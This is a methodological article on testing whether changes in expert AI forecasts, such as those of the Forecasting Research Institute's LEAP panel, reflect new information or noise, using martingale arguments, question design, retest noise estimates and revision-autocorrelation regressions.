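# Testing whether changes in expert AI forecasts are signal or noise about gradual social change

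## What a forecast revision can and cannot show

Expert forecasting panels repeatedly ask the same people the same questions. Each round of the survey is a wave, and a revision is the change in one person's answer to the same question between two dates. Such panels now track expert opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts' average rating of AI's likely effect on society in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 when the same experts answered again nine months later, on a scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

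Over those nine months, evidence may have come in that AI would change society more than the experts had assumed, or the mood may have shifted. The period was noisy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading AI laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Either explanation could produce a rise of 0.2, so the number alone cannot show which is right.

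Larger revisions raise the same doubt. The report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models largely drafted and researchers at the think tank RAND checked, describes two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. According to the report, question framing changes the answers by 10 to 15 years. Framing cannot explain a shift between two surveys that use the same wording, but people who give such different dates when the same question is phrased differently do not hold those dates very firmly.

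### Why gradual change is slow to check

Waiting for the outcome is a poor way to judge forecasts of structural change, meaning a gradual shift in how work, institutions or daily life operate. Unlike an election, such a shift has no single event that marks it.

Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasts about AI tend to conflate: the first system with some capability, the deployment of that capability in ordinary products and workplaces, and the onset of measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between them can be long. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. Still, a panelist asked about society in 2040 may see new capabilities every month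 and almost no evidence that could be used to score her forecast.

Forecasts of slow change can take decades to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined judgments that forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about things that rarely change, over horizons of five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues did the analysis in 2022 and 2023, too late to help anyone who had to decide in 1997 whom to believe.

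Waiting until a forecast's date does not always show whether it was right. The foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts and found many too vague to mark as true or false. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for instance if the statistic it depends on is no longer reliable by that date.

The alternative is to look at the revisions themselves. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe this approach as "agnostic" because an observer who doesn't know the right forecast can still check whether someone's changes of mind fit the pattern expected from rational learning.

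### The expected revision is zero

If a forecaster expects that next year she will, on average, give an event a 60% chance, she should give it a 60% chance now. Her current forecast should already reflect whatever she expects to learn.

The proof is short. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Write I₀ for everything the forecaster knows today, and I₁ for everything she will know next year. Her probability today is the expected value of X given what she knows, p₀ = E[X | I₀], and next year it will be p₁ = E[X | I₁]. Today she cannot say what p₁ will be, because she has not yet learned what I₁ adds. But she can average over the possibilities:

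E[p₁ | I₀] = E[ E[X | I₁] | I₀ ] = E[X | I₀] = p₀

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. An average of averages equals the overall average when each is weighted by how often it applies. For example, a school's mean mark equals the mean of its class averages when each class is weighted by its size. This step assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing between the two dates and expects to reason properly at the later one.

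For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and the event happens in 60 of them, so p₀ is 60%. A report due next year is encouraging in 75 of the futures, and the event happens in 54 of those. It is discouraging in the other 25, and the event happens in 6 of those. The forecaster should move to 54/75, or 72%, after an encouraging report and to 6/25, or 24%, after a discouraging one. Her expected forecast next year is therefore 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 24% = 54% + 6% = 60%, which equals p₀ because the report only divides the same 60 futures into two groups.

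Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its current value. The proof holds whether X is a yes-or-no event or a rating of AI's impact in 2040, provided that the target stays the same from wave to wave.

If panelists forecast rationally, they revise only in response to new information, so what they already knew cannot predict their average revision. If answers in one survey wave predict revisions in the next, then either panelists did not use all the information they had or something other than information changed their forecasts.

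However, unpredictable revisions are compatible with both careful learning and no learning. A panelist who answers 60% in every wave, whatever happens, passes the test because her revisions average zero.

### Movement and runs are both allowed

A rational person's beliefs can change even when the expected revision is zero. In the count above, the forecaster is certain to move, by either 12 points or 36. Large moves are a problem only if they happen too often. As Augenblick and Rabin put it, someone who gives an event a 5% chance should jump to 100% no more than one time in twenty.

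The property also allows a run of revisions in one direction. This matters more for panels, because runs tend to attract attention. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election in three weeks if he avoids a gaffe and lose if he commits one. With an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning starts at one in eight. (The paper gives the weekly chance of a gaffe as one quarter, but its figures fit only one half.) If he makes no gaffe, a perfectly rational observer's probability that he wins goes 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1. She revises upward three times in a row, by a larger amount each time, without making a mistake. In the other seven cases out of eight her probability ends by falling to zero, and the average over all eight cases is 1/8 at every date.

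A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of a revision, but the expected change must be zero. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise, but she gains nothing by raising it beforehand, because a 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

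Questions with deadlines routinely produce this sort of drift. A reader's comment under *Predictable updating about AI risk* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year until 2050 and no chance afterwards. With 24 years to go, the total chance is about 21.4%. After one quiet year it is about 20.6%, and it keeps falling with each further quiet year. A panel that answered such a question rationally would lower its forecast in each wave as long as nothing happened, without any change of mood. Three or four waves in the same direction therefore prove little by themselves, because they may belong to a series whose rare large correction has not yet arrived.

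### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in himself and in other people. When a new AI model comes out, many people who had not worried about existential risk from misaligned AI (a catastrophe for humanity caused by systems whose aims differ from ours) become much more worried after trying it. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected a model about that good at about that time, their earlier forecasts should already have reflected that worry.

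His worked example uses GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because the future model is far away and abstract, she may guess that seeing a scary smart GPT-6 would bring her estimate to only 20%, which makes today's estimate 18%. When the model arrives and she sees that it is scary smart, she says 50% after all.

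In principle, this mistake could cost her money. Today she would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. The sale would go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, and she expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, she will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

The martingale property also limits how far worry can be expected to grow. A forecaster should not think it more than 50% likely that her probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. If she were at 5% and saw a 60% chance of later being at 10% or more, her expected future probability would be at least 6%, so she should not be at 5% now. Carlsmith applies this to himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the kind of systems that could cause one would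 arrive at 65%. Together these implied that he would feel about 92% safe when faced with such systems. He did not expect to feel that way, and he more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

Some growth in worry is legitimate. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat passenger on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is now 8%, and she should expect, with 80% confidence, that it will soon be 10%. Someone who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out fine may similarly expect to grow more anxious before she relaxes. But passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign justifies a rise of only two points. If the passenger then announces 50%, she has either learned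 something more or was not taking her earlier numbers seriously.

Forecasters can rationally expect to revise an estimate in a particular direction if they do not trust their future judgment. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying who knows that on board she will think a crash much more likely. She is right not to raise her estimate today.

The other complication, which matters more for anyone reading a panel, is that a predictable revision is evidence against the earlier forecast but not necessarily against the later one. Carlsmith advises someone who finds that her old number was far too low to say "oops" and raise it, however badly that reflects on her earlier judgment. So a panel whose forecasts drift upward predictably may be following a mood, or it may be recognizing something true later than it should have.

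### Five things that move an answer

When a panel's average forecast rises, people hope it is because the panelists learned something new that bears on the question. But three other causes can move many panelists in the same direction at once. One is mood, a general shift toward optimism or pessimism about AI, which tends to affect answers to every question about AI regardless of what it asks.

News salience is how prominent a subject is in the news, regardless of its value as evidence. Carlsmith unintentionally illustrates this. In April 2023 he opened a paper in which researchers had put 25 artificial characters into a small simulated town, and he felt drawn toward the idea that we live in a simulation. The paper was vivid and in front of him, but he learned almost nothing new from it, because the year before he would have given a very high probability to seeing a paper like that.

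Herding means moving one's answer toward the group's for reasons other than the information the group holds. Moving toward the group isn't always herding, because other people's opinions can be evidence. Carlsmith points out that someone whose worry has grown while AI stayed on trend may have been responding, without keeping track of it, to the rest of the world starting to share that worry. An observer who sees only a panelist's answers can't tell whether she learned from her colleagues or merely conformed.

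The fifth source, answer noise, is variation in a person's answers that reflects no change of belief. Grace suggested that one possible cause is that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at a time, and which part varies from day to day. Rational beliefs should rarely swing back and forth like this. Another reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that a forecaster should see at most about a 0.5% chance of her own estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Noise that is independent from person to person largely cancels in the average of a big panel. The other four sources need not cancel, so interpreting a steady rise in the average requires some way to distinguish them.

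The first step is to choose questions that allow a test. The next is to check whether revisions are predictable and whether they are larger than the reduction in uncertainty that comes with them. The remaining steps are to separate the rival causes of the revisions, try the method on slow past trends whose outcomes are known, and apply it to the current AI panels.

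## Choosing questions and answers that can be tested

The proof that expected revisions are zero works only if X is the same thing in both waves. Many survey questions don't meet this condition, so panelists can answer them faultlessly and still produce predictable revisions. A researcher therefore has to identify which questions meet it before testing the answers.

### Targets that stay put and targets that move

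A fixed-event forecast has a target that stays the same, such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030. A nowcast is a judgment of how things stand today, so its target moves. Suppose AI assists in 4% of work hours this year and everyone expects 6% next year. A well-informed panelist answers 4% now and 6% in a year. Her answer has risen by a predictable two points, but she hasn't changed her mind, because the two answers concern different years.

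Questions about "ten years from now" fail in the same way, though less visibly. An answer given in 2026 is about 2036, and one given in 2027 is about 2037. If people expect the quantity to grow, their answers will rise each year by about one year's expected growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains both kinds of question. Its first three waves drew 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the institute asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts expected a positive one. If the institute repeats the question in 2027 with the same wording, the 20 years will end in 2047 instead of 2046. The same wave's question about society in 2040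 doesn't have this problem because its date is fixed.

Repeated nowcasts are still useful as a record of social conditions. They can also be used in an efficiency test if they refer to the same period. For example, judgments made in 2026 and 2027 of how many work hours AI assisted in November 2024 estimate the same quantity.

### Why arrival dates mislead

Many AI surveys and many questions on the forecasting site Metaculus ask when something will arrive. The usual answer, a median date, drifts later by itself, even though these look like fixed-event forecasts because the event is the same in every wave.

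Suppose a panelist thinks that some AI capability could arrive at any time, at a constant rate of 5% a year. Statisticians call this rate a hazard, meaning the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The probability that it arrives within t years is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−0.05t)

where e^(−0.05t) is the chance of still waiting after t years. Over one year this gives 4.9%. That is slightly below 5% because the rate acts only on the chance that the event is still to come, and that chance shrinks during the year.

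The median wait is the time at which the chance of still waiting falls to one half, which is 0.693/0.05, or 13.9 years. If nothing has happened by next year, the rate is still 5% and the median wait is still 13.9 years, so the median date moves one year later each year. The table follows this panelist through four years with no arrival or other news.

| Start of | Median arrival date | Probability of arrival by the start of 2040 | The same, rounded to the nearest 5% |
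|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | November 2039 | 50.3% | 50% |
| 2027 | November 2040 | 47.8% | 50% |
| 2028 | November 2041 | 45.1% | 45% |
| 2029 | November 2042 | 42.3% | 40% |
| 2030 | November 2043 | 39.3% | 40% |

Someone who saw only the dates would think she was steadily losing confidence, though her view of the technology had not changed. A date that doesn't change is just as misleading. If she still says November 2039 in 2027, her rate must have risen to 5.4% a year, and to 7.8% if she says it again in 2031. A panel whose median date hasn't moved for five years may have become much more bullish.

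Her probability of arrival by 2040 also falls in years when the capability doesn't arrive, as forecasts with a deadline do, but the martingale property accounts for the fall. At the start of 2026, there is a 4.88% chance that the capability arrives during the year, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 95.12% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 47.80%. The weighted average is 4.88% + 45.46% = 50.34%, which is her starting probability.

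If the researcher tests only the questions that are still open, he throws away the 4.88% and finds a predictable decline. When he pools many questions, he can avoid this by keeping those whose events have happened in the data, with a final value of 100%. When he has only one question, he can also ask each panelist for h, the chance that the event happens before the next wave. If it doesn't happen, and nothing else has changed her view, her next answer should be

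(p₀ − h) / (1 − h)

where p₀ is her present answer. With p₀ at 50.34% and h at 4.88%, this gives 47.80%. If she answers 50.3% again, she has revised upward by 2.5 points, although her stated number is the same.

This correction doesn't work for median dates. Even when the average includes the years in which the capability arrives, the expected median a year from now is 14.2 years after the start of 2026, against 13.9 today, because the martingale property applies to averages and a median isn't an average. Surveys should therefore collect probabilities for several fixed dates. Murphy and colleagues did this by asking whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Three such probabilities give much the same curve as a set of arrival dates, and each probability can be tested.

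### Questions that the panel itself will settle

Some fixed-date questions, such as LEAP's on artificial general intelligence (AGI), have a target that depends on what people will think. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast agreement that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100, and then the year in which they expected this agreement if it came at all.

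The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement comes before 2100, the median answers for the year were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline year of 2050 is easy to misread, because an expert with exactly these views would give only a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of agreement by 2050, along with 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The two answers should be multiplied for each expert before averaging, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

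A conditional date can also move the wrong way. Suppose an expert becomes convinced that if AGI has not arrived by 2060, it never will. She lowers her probability of AGI by 2100 because she now rules out arrival after 2060. For the same reason, her median date conditional on arrival moves earlier, which looks like growing optimism about the pace of AI.

Multiplying out removes that problem, but the forecast still depends on a vote. Suppose a panelist thinks that in 2040 the share of colleagues who say AGI exists is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 60%. The chance of a majority is then one in three. If she comes to expect the share to be five points higher, the range becomes 35% to 65% and the chance rises to one in two. Her forecast has moved by 17 points without any change in her view of what AI systems will be able to do in 2040. The vote also makes it impossible to tell herding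 from good forecasting, because a panelist who adjusts her answer to follow her colleagues' opinions is doing what the question requires.

LEAP's first wave shows how easily a forecast of opinion can be mistaken for a forecast of events. The institute described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In "rapid progress", for example, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers objected that no one had given a probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario.

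An expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ a good deal from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 85% of the panel will recognise it if it happens and 15% will claim to see it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%. Another expert might give the same answer because he is certain that progress will not be rapid and that 29% of the panel will say it was. If the researchers could confuse a share of votes with a probability, some panelists probably did too, and a clearer question in a later wave could change their answers without changing their beliefs.

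The institute asks in this roundabout way because it pays prizes for accuracy and can't pay them on a question that nobody can settle. Where no outside data exist, Murphy and colleagues plan to settle questions with the panel's own nowcasts on the due date. They cite research in which pooled judgments of this sort proved accurate. The question about AI's impact in 2040 instead asks for the panelist's own view. The institute has said it will never settle that question, so it awards prizes only for well-argued explanations.

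The vote share in December 2030 is a fixed target, so the martingale property holds for forecasts of it. But a revision is hard to interpret, because it may be about AI or about the panel. Even the panel's make-up may change. When the institute asked the question, it told panelists that 10% of LEAP's experts were economists, but in the paper's final count of the first three waves they were 20%. The institute has promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the membership changes significantly. A simpler safeguard is to ask each panelist for both her own probability and her forecast of the vote. If only her forecast of the vote changes, the revision reflects a change in her view of the other panelists.

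### Which number to take from an answer

LEAP collects probabilities, single best estimates and quantiles, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A quantile is the value that a panelist thinks the outcome has a given chance of falling below. Only some of these answers should behave like a martingale, and the scoring rule helps to show which. Murphy and colleagues score single estimates by their squared error, so a panelist does best by reporting the average of the outcomes she thinks possible. They score quantiles with a rule that rewards her for reporting the true quantile, so the middle one is a median.

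The difference between a forecaster's median and mean matters when the possible outcomes are lopsided. Suppose a panelist thinks a measure has a 60% chance of ending at 0 and a 40% chance of ending at 100, and that she will learn which next year. Her median is 0 today, but next year it has a 40% chance of being 100, so its expected value is 40. Her mean is 40 today, and its expected value next year is also 40. A researcher who has only medians will find a predictable upward revision even though the panelist made no error.

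The most likely value has the same defect. In LEAP's question on AI's impact in 2040, the share of experts who gave "technology of the century" the highest probability rose from 38% to 53% between the first wave and the eighth. An expert can change which level they rate most likely by moving one point of probability from one level to the next. Each expert spread 100 points over the six levels, so the researcher can compute each person's average level and test that average instead.

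For a quantity without natural levels, it is better to ask for the probability that it will exceed each of several fixed thresholds than to ask for quantiles. Three quantiles do not determine an average unless the researcher assumes a shape for the rest of the distribution. Murphy and colleagues fit such shapes but warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

### Keeping the waves comparable

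A question's wording must stay the same each time it is asked, along with everything else the panelist sees. Murphy and colleagues consider the chance to improve questions when they ask them again a benefit of a long-running panel, but rewording a question means the new answers no longer continue the same series. They had to drop a question on AI in schools from the analysis because panelists read it in opposite ways. Asking a corrected version next year will produce a first answer, with no earlier answer to compare it with.

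Background figures can cause the same problem. Before forecasting how many work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, LEAP's panelists saw that the current figure was about 2%. A later revision of that estimate gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A panelist who reached the median forecast of 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would now reach 37%, because a 2024 statistic was corrected. When a change can't be avoided, the institute could show the old version to a random half of the panel and the new version to the other half. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would then measure the effect of the change.

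The thing being measured can also change. LEAP asks about scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. If Epoch changes the set in any way other than adding a harder tier, LEAP's rules provide for testing models on the April 2025 version.

The researcher should then compare matched respondents, the people who answered the same question in both waves. The number of experts completing LEAP surveys fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If half of 100 panelists answer 20% and half answer 60%, the average is 40%. If 25 of the low group then leave and nobody revises a forecast, the average rises to 46.7%, while the average revision among the 75 who stayed is zero. The institute's comparison of the first and eighth waves used 264 matched experts and superforecasters. LEAP also weights its respondents to resemble the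 population it invited. A researcher should give each person the same weight in both waves, since a change of weights can otherwise look like a change of opinion. Matched results describe only the people who stayed. Those who left may have changed their minds differently, and weighting may not correct for this.

Each answer also needs its own date. LEAP's eighth wave was open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included questions on how long a software task AI models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, at an 80% success rate. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The median expert's forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. A panelist who answered on May 10 could have known about the new result, but one who answered on April 21 could not. Treating their answers as simultaneous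 would confuse the effect of news with disagreement between experts. LEAP's panelists can also edit their answers for a short time after a wave opens, and the institute's analysis uses the last version. Keeping every version, with the time it was submitted, would give researchers a few more revisions to study.

Data cleaning can produce revisions too. Murphy and colleagues raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, because a model had already scored that much. This is sensible within one wave, but the floor rises whenever the record does. If the record rose between two waves, a panelist who carelessly typed 10% in both would appear to have revised upward. Murphy and colleagues report that their checks changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts. Researchers should still keep the raw answers and run the tests on both the raw and cleaned data.

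Rounding is harder to undo. Many people give probabilities in multiples of five or ten. The last column of the table above shows the answers of the panelist with the constant 5% rate, rounded to the nearest 5%. Her true probability falls by between 2.5 and 3 points every year, but her stated answer stays the same, falls by five points twice, then stays the same again. These steps mostly average out across a large panel, but in one person's record they look like indifference followed by sudden doubt. Panelists should be able to enter any whole percentage, and decimals for small probabilities. The researcher should also note which panelists only use round numbers and check whether the result holds without them.

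### Measuring answer noise

Careful preparation does not eliminate answer noise, but a researcher can measure it by asking panelists the same question twice within a few days, before their beliefs have had much reason to change.

An expert's stated answer can be treated as her belief plus an error. If her belief is the same both times she is asked, the difference between her two answers is the difference between the two errors. When the errors are independent and equally large on average, the mean squared difference is twice the mean squared error of a single answer. The researcher can therefore estimate the mean squared error by squaring each person's difference, averaging over people and halving the result.

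For example, suppose four panelists answer 30%, 50%, 20% and 70%, and a few days later 40%, 50%, 15% and 65%. The differences are 10, 0, −5 and −5 points. Their squares average 37.5, and half of that is 18.75. The square root, about 4.3 points, is the typical error in one answer. If the same panel's squared revisions between two yearly waves average 100, noise alone would account for 37.5. The remaining 62.5 would come from real changes of belief, typically about eight points. Four panelists are far too few for a reliable estimate. With 100 panelists, the estimate of the mean squared error would typically be off by about 14% if the errors follow a bell curve, and by more if a few panelists answer erratically.

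The differences in this example average zero. When differences don't average zero, the whole group has shifted between the two surveys, and the researcher should subtract the average difference before squaring. Such shifts are common. In *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, Curley and Golden (1996) argued for checking directly whether the centre or the spread of the answers has moved. In their data, shifts in the centre were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in the spread, and did not tend to go in one direction.

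Retests of this kind show that noise can be large. In *Measuring subjective survival expectations*, de Bresser (2019) found that people in a nationally representative Dutch sample gave estimates of their own chances of living to a given age that had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 between two surveys in the same month. If errors are independent and equally large in both surveys, a correlation of 0.6 means that 40% of the variance in a single survey's answers (their average squared distance from the mean) is noise. An earlier version, *Test-Retest reliability of subjective survival expectations*, reports weaker correlations among those over 65. AI experts may answer questions in their own field more consistently, but the Dutch results don't show whether they do.

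A high correlation between two surveys would not show that revisions are reliable. de Bresser (2016) separates the reliability of differences between people from the reliability of changes in one person's beliefs, and only the second matters here. Suppose panelists' true beliefs typically differ from the average by 20 points, a variance of 400. With the noise variance of 18.75 from the example, the correlation between test and retest would be 400/418.75, or 0.96. If beliefs then typically change by three points in a year, real change adds 9 to the average squared revision and noise adds 37.5. About four fifths of the variation in revisions would be noise.

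For this reason LEAP, or any similar panel, should publish its own noise estimate for each type of question. Noise makes successive revisions seem to reverse each other and makes beliefs seem to move more than they did, and readers need the estimate to correct for this. Panelists who remember their earlier answers will repeat them, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. The retest should therefore not display those answers, and it works best as part of a longer questionnaire with the questions in a different order. A longer gap gives panelists more time to forget their answers, but also more time for real news to change their views. A week or two is a reasonable compromise, and if a major model comes out in the meantime, the researcher should repeat the exercise.

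## Testing whether one revision predicts the next

A researcher who has fixed-event questions, matched respondents and an estimate of answer noise can start testing the revisions. The standard test comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who defined a forecast as efficient in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) if it contains all the information available when it was made. Nobody can list everything a panelist knew on the day she answered, so Nordhaus tested a narrower property called weak efficiency, which requires only that she has used the information in her own past forecasts, which she certainly had.

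### Regressing each revision on the one before

Write rₜ for the revision between wave t−1 and wave t. The researcher plots each revision against the previous one and fits the straight line that comes closest to the points:

rₜ = a + b·rₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here b is the slope, a is the intercept and eₜ is the error. If b is 0.4 and a is zero, a panelist who has just raised her forecast by ten points will on average raise it by another four in the next wave. The slope roughly equals the revision autocorrelation, the correlation between one revision and the next, when revisions are about as spread out in one wave as in the next.

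If forecasts are efficient, a and b are both zero. By the martingale property, rₜ averages zero given anything the forecaster knew at wave t−1, which includes rₜ₋₁. Revisions should therefore average zero whether the previous revision was a big rise, a small rise or a fall, so the line is flat at zero.

*Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains that a forecast's error today equals the sum of all its later revisions, because the forecast must match the true value once the outcome is known. Anyone who can predict those revisions can therefore predict part of the error. An efficient forecast follows a spiky path to the outcome, so a smooth path suggests that each revision helped predict the next.

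Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated. If positive and negative results had been equally likely, about 25 would have been positive. The tests may not have been independent, since forecasts made at the same time respond to much the same news, but such a lopsided result is hard to explain by chance.

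### A worked example

Suppose a panelist gives these probabilities for the same event over six waves: 20%, 22%, 25%, 29%, 31%, 32%. Her five revisions are +2, +3, +4, +2 and +1, which make four pairs of successive revisions:

| Previous revision | Next revision | Product | Previous revision squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **28** | **33** |

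If the researcher sets the intercept to zero, as efficiency predicts, the slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, 28/33 = 0.85. If he estimates the intercept instead, the slope falls to 0.18 and the intercept is 2.0, because the intercept now captures the forecaster's steady rise of about two points per wave. With a series this short he should report both versions, because a slope near zero with a large intercept still describes a forecaster whose revisions are predictable. With four waves, a single question gives only two data points, and a line can always pass exactly through both, so he can't use the second version.

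A slope of 0.85 is weak evidence that one revision predicts the next, because it is estimated from four pairs of revisions. If each revision is independent and equally likely to be up or down, five revisions will all go in the same direction one time in 16. The three revisions from a question asked in four waves will do so one time in four.

More waves won't remove the predictable decline in forecasts with a deadline, described in the previous section. The panelist who believed in a constant 5% yearly chance of arrival made no mistake, but the slope of her answers over four quiet years is 1.06 unless the researcher makes one of the corrections from that section.

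### What the sign of the slope means

The usual interpretation of a positive slope is that forecasters absorb news slowly. Suppose each revision is followed by another a third as large. News that moves the forecast by three points now will move it by one more point in the next wave, then by a third of a point, and so on. The total is 4.5 points, so the first revision was only two thirds of the full response.

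When forecasters absorb new information slowly, their warnings come late. World Economics' *Economic Forecasts* reports that, from 1990 onwards, forecasters revised their growth forecasts for 14 major economies so smoothly that they did not call a recession until fairly late in the year it happened.

Forecasters may have reasons to revise slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They found that the forecasters processed new information slowly, which fits an aversion to large, rapid changes. Dovern and Weisser (2008), in *Are They Really Rational?*, studied forecasts for the G7 countries and found slow adjustment mainly in forecasts of economic growth. They suggest that clients and journalists watch growth forecasts most closely,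 so a forecaster who changes them often risks looking unreliable. Positive slopes can also arise without any reluctance to revise, either from averaging the answers of people who hold different information or from learning about a trend that is itself changing slowly. Later sections cover both causes.

A negative slope means that forecasters tend to take back part of their last revision. They may have overreacted to the news and then corrected themselves, or there may have been no news and only answer noise. As Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, report, Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, found negative slopes in the forecasts of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Five of his ten estimates differed from zero by more than chance would readily explain. Franses and colleagues collected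 slopes from several studies:

| Forecasts | Quantity | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute (UK) | GDP | −0.41 |
| National Institute (UK) | Inflation | −0.23 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Corn crop | 0.40 |
| US Department of Agriculture | Soybean crop | 0.21 |
| Individual forecasters, G7 countries | GDP | 0.09 |
| Individual forecasters, G7 countries | Inflation | −0.04 |
| Average of forecasters, 12 industrial countries | GDP | 0.31 |
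| Average of forecasters, 12 industrial countries | Inflation | 0.16 |
| Average of forecasters, 18 industrial countries | GDP | 0.33 |

The last five rows come from one firm's surveys, Consensus Economics. The slopes are near zero for individual forecasters but clearly positive for the averages. A researcher who tests only a panel's average may therefore find slow absorption that wouldn't appear in the members' individual forecasts.

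Franses and colleagues warn that many studies used biased standard errors (estimates of how far a result may be off by chance), so they probably rejected efficiency too often. They also argue that the sign of a slope can't identify its cause. In their model, a forecast is the sum of a statistical model's prediction and the forecaster's intuition, and several quite different relationships between intuition and news give the same slope. A clearly positive slope usually requires forecasters to underreact to current news and overreact to older news, and the two effects can't be told apart without estimating the news and the intuition separately.

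### Why noise produces a slope of −0.5

Suppose a panelist's belief never changes and her answers vary only because of noise. If the errors in three successive answers are e₁, e₂ and e₃, her revisions are e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. The error e₂ appears in both with opposite signs, so answering too high in the second wave raises her first revision and lowers her second.

Suppose the errors are independent and each answer has mean squared error s². The average product of the two revisions is −s², because e₂ is the only error they share. The average squared revision is 2s², because each revision contains two errors. The slope is therefore −s²/(2s²) = −0.5. Franses and colleagues get the same figure for a forecaster who ignores the data and, at each date, follows an intuition unrelated to the previous one.

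Most panels have real changes of belief as well as noise. If V is the average squared change in true belief and β is the true slope, the measured slope is

b = (βV − s²) / (V + 2s²)

The invented panel in the previous section had a noise variance s² of 18.75 and an average squared revision of 100, of which V was 62.5. If its members were efficient, with β equal to zero, the measured slope would be −18.75/100, or −0.19, which a reader could mistake for overreaction. If the true slope were 0.3, βV would be 18.75, which would cancel the −18.75 from noise. The measured slope would then be zero, and the panel would pass the test even though it absorbed news slowly.

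In the six-wave example, small errors are enough to eliminate the slope. Suppose the panelist's true beliefs are still 20, 22, 25, 29, 31 and 32, but she states 20, 24, 24, 30, 30 and 32. None of her answers is off by more than two points. Her revisions are now +4, 0, +6, 0 and +2. Every pair of consecutive revisions contains a zero, so all the products are zero and the slope with no intercept falls from 0.85 to 0.

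If the researcher has an estimate of s² from a retest, he can reverse the formula. With T for the average squared revision as measured, the true slope is

β = (bT + s²) / (T − 2s²)

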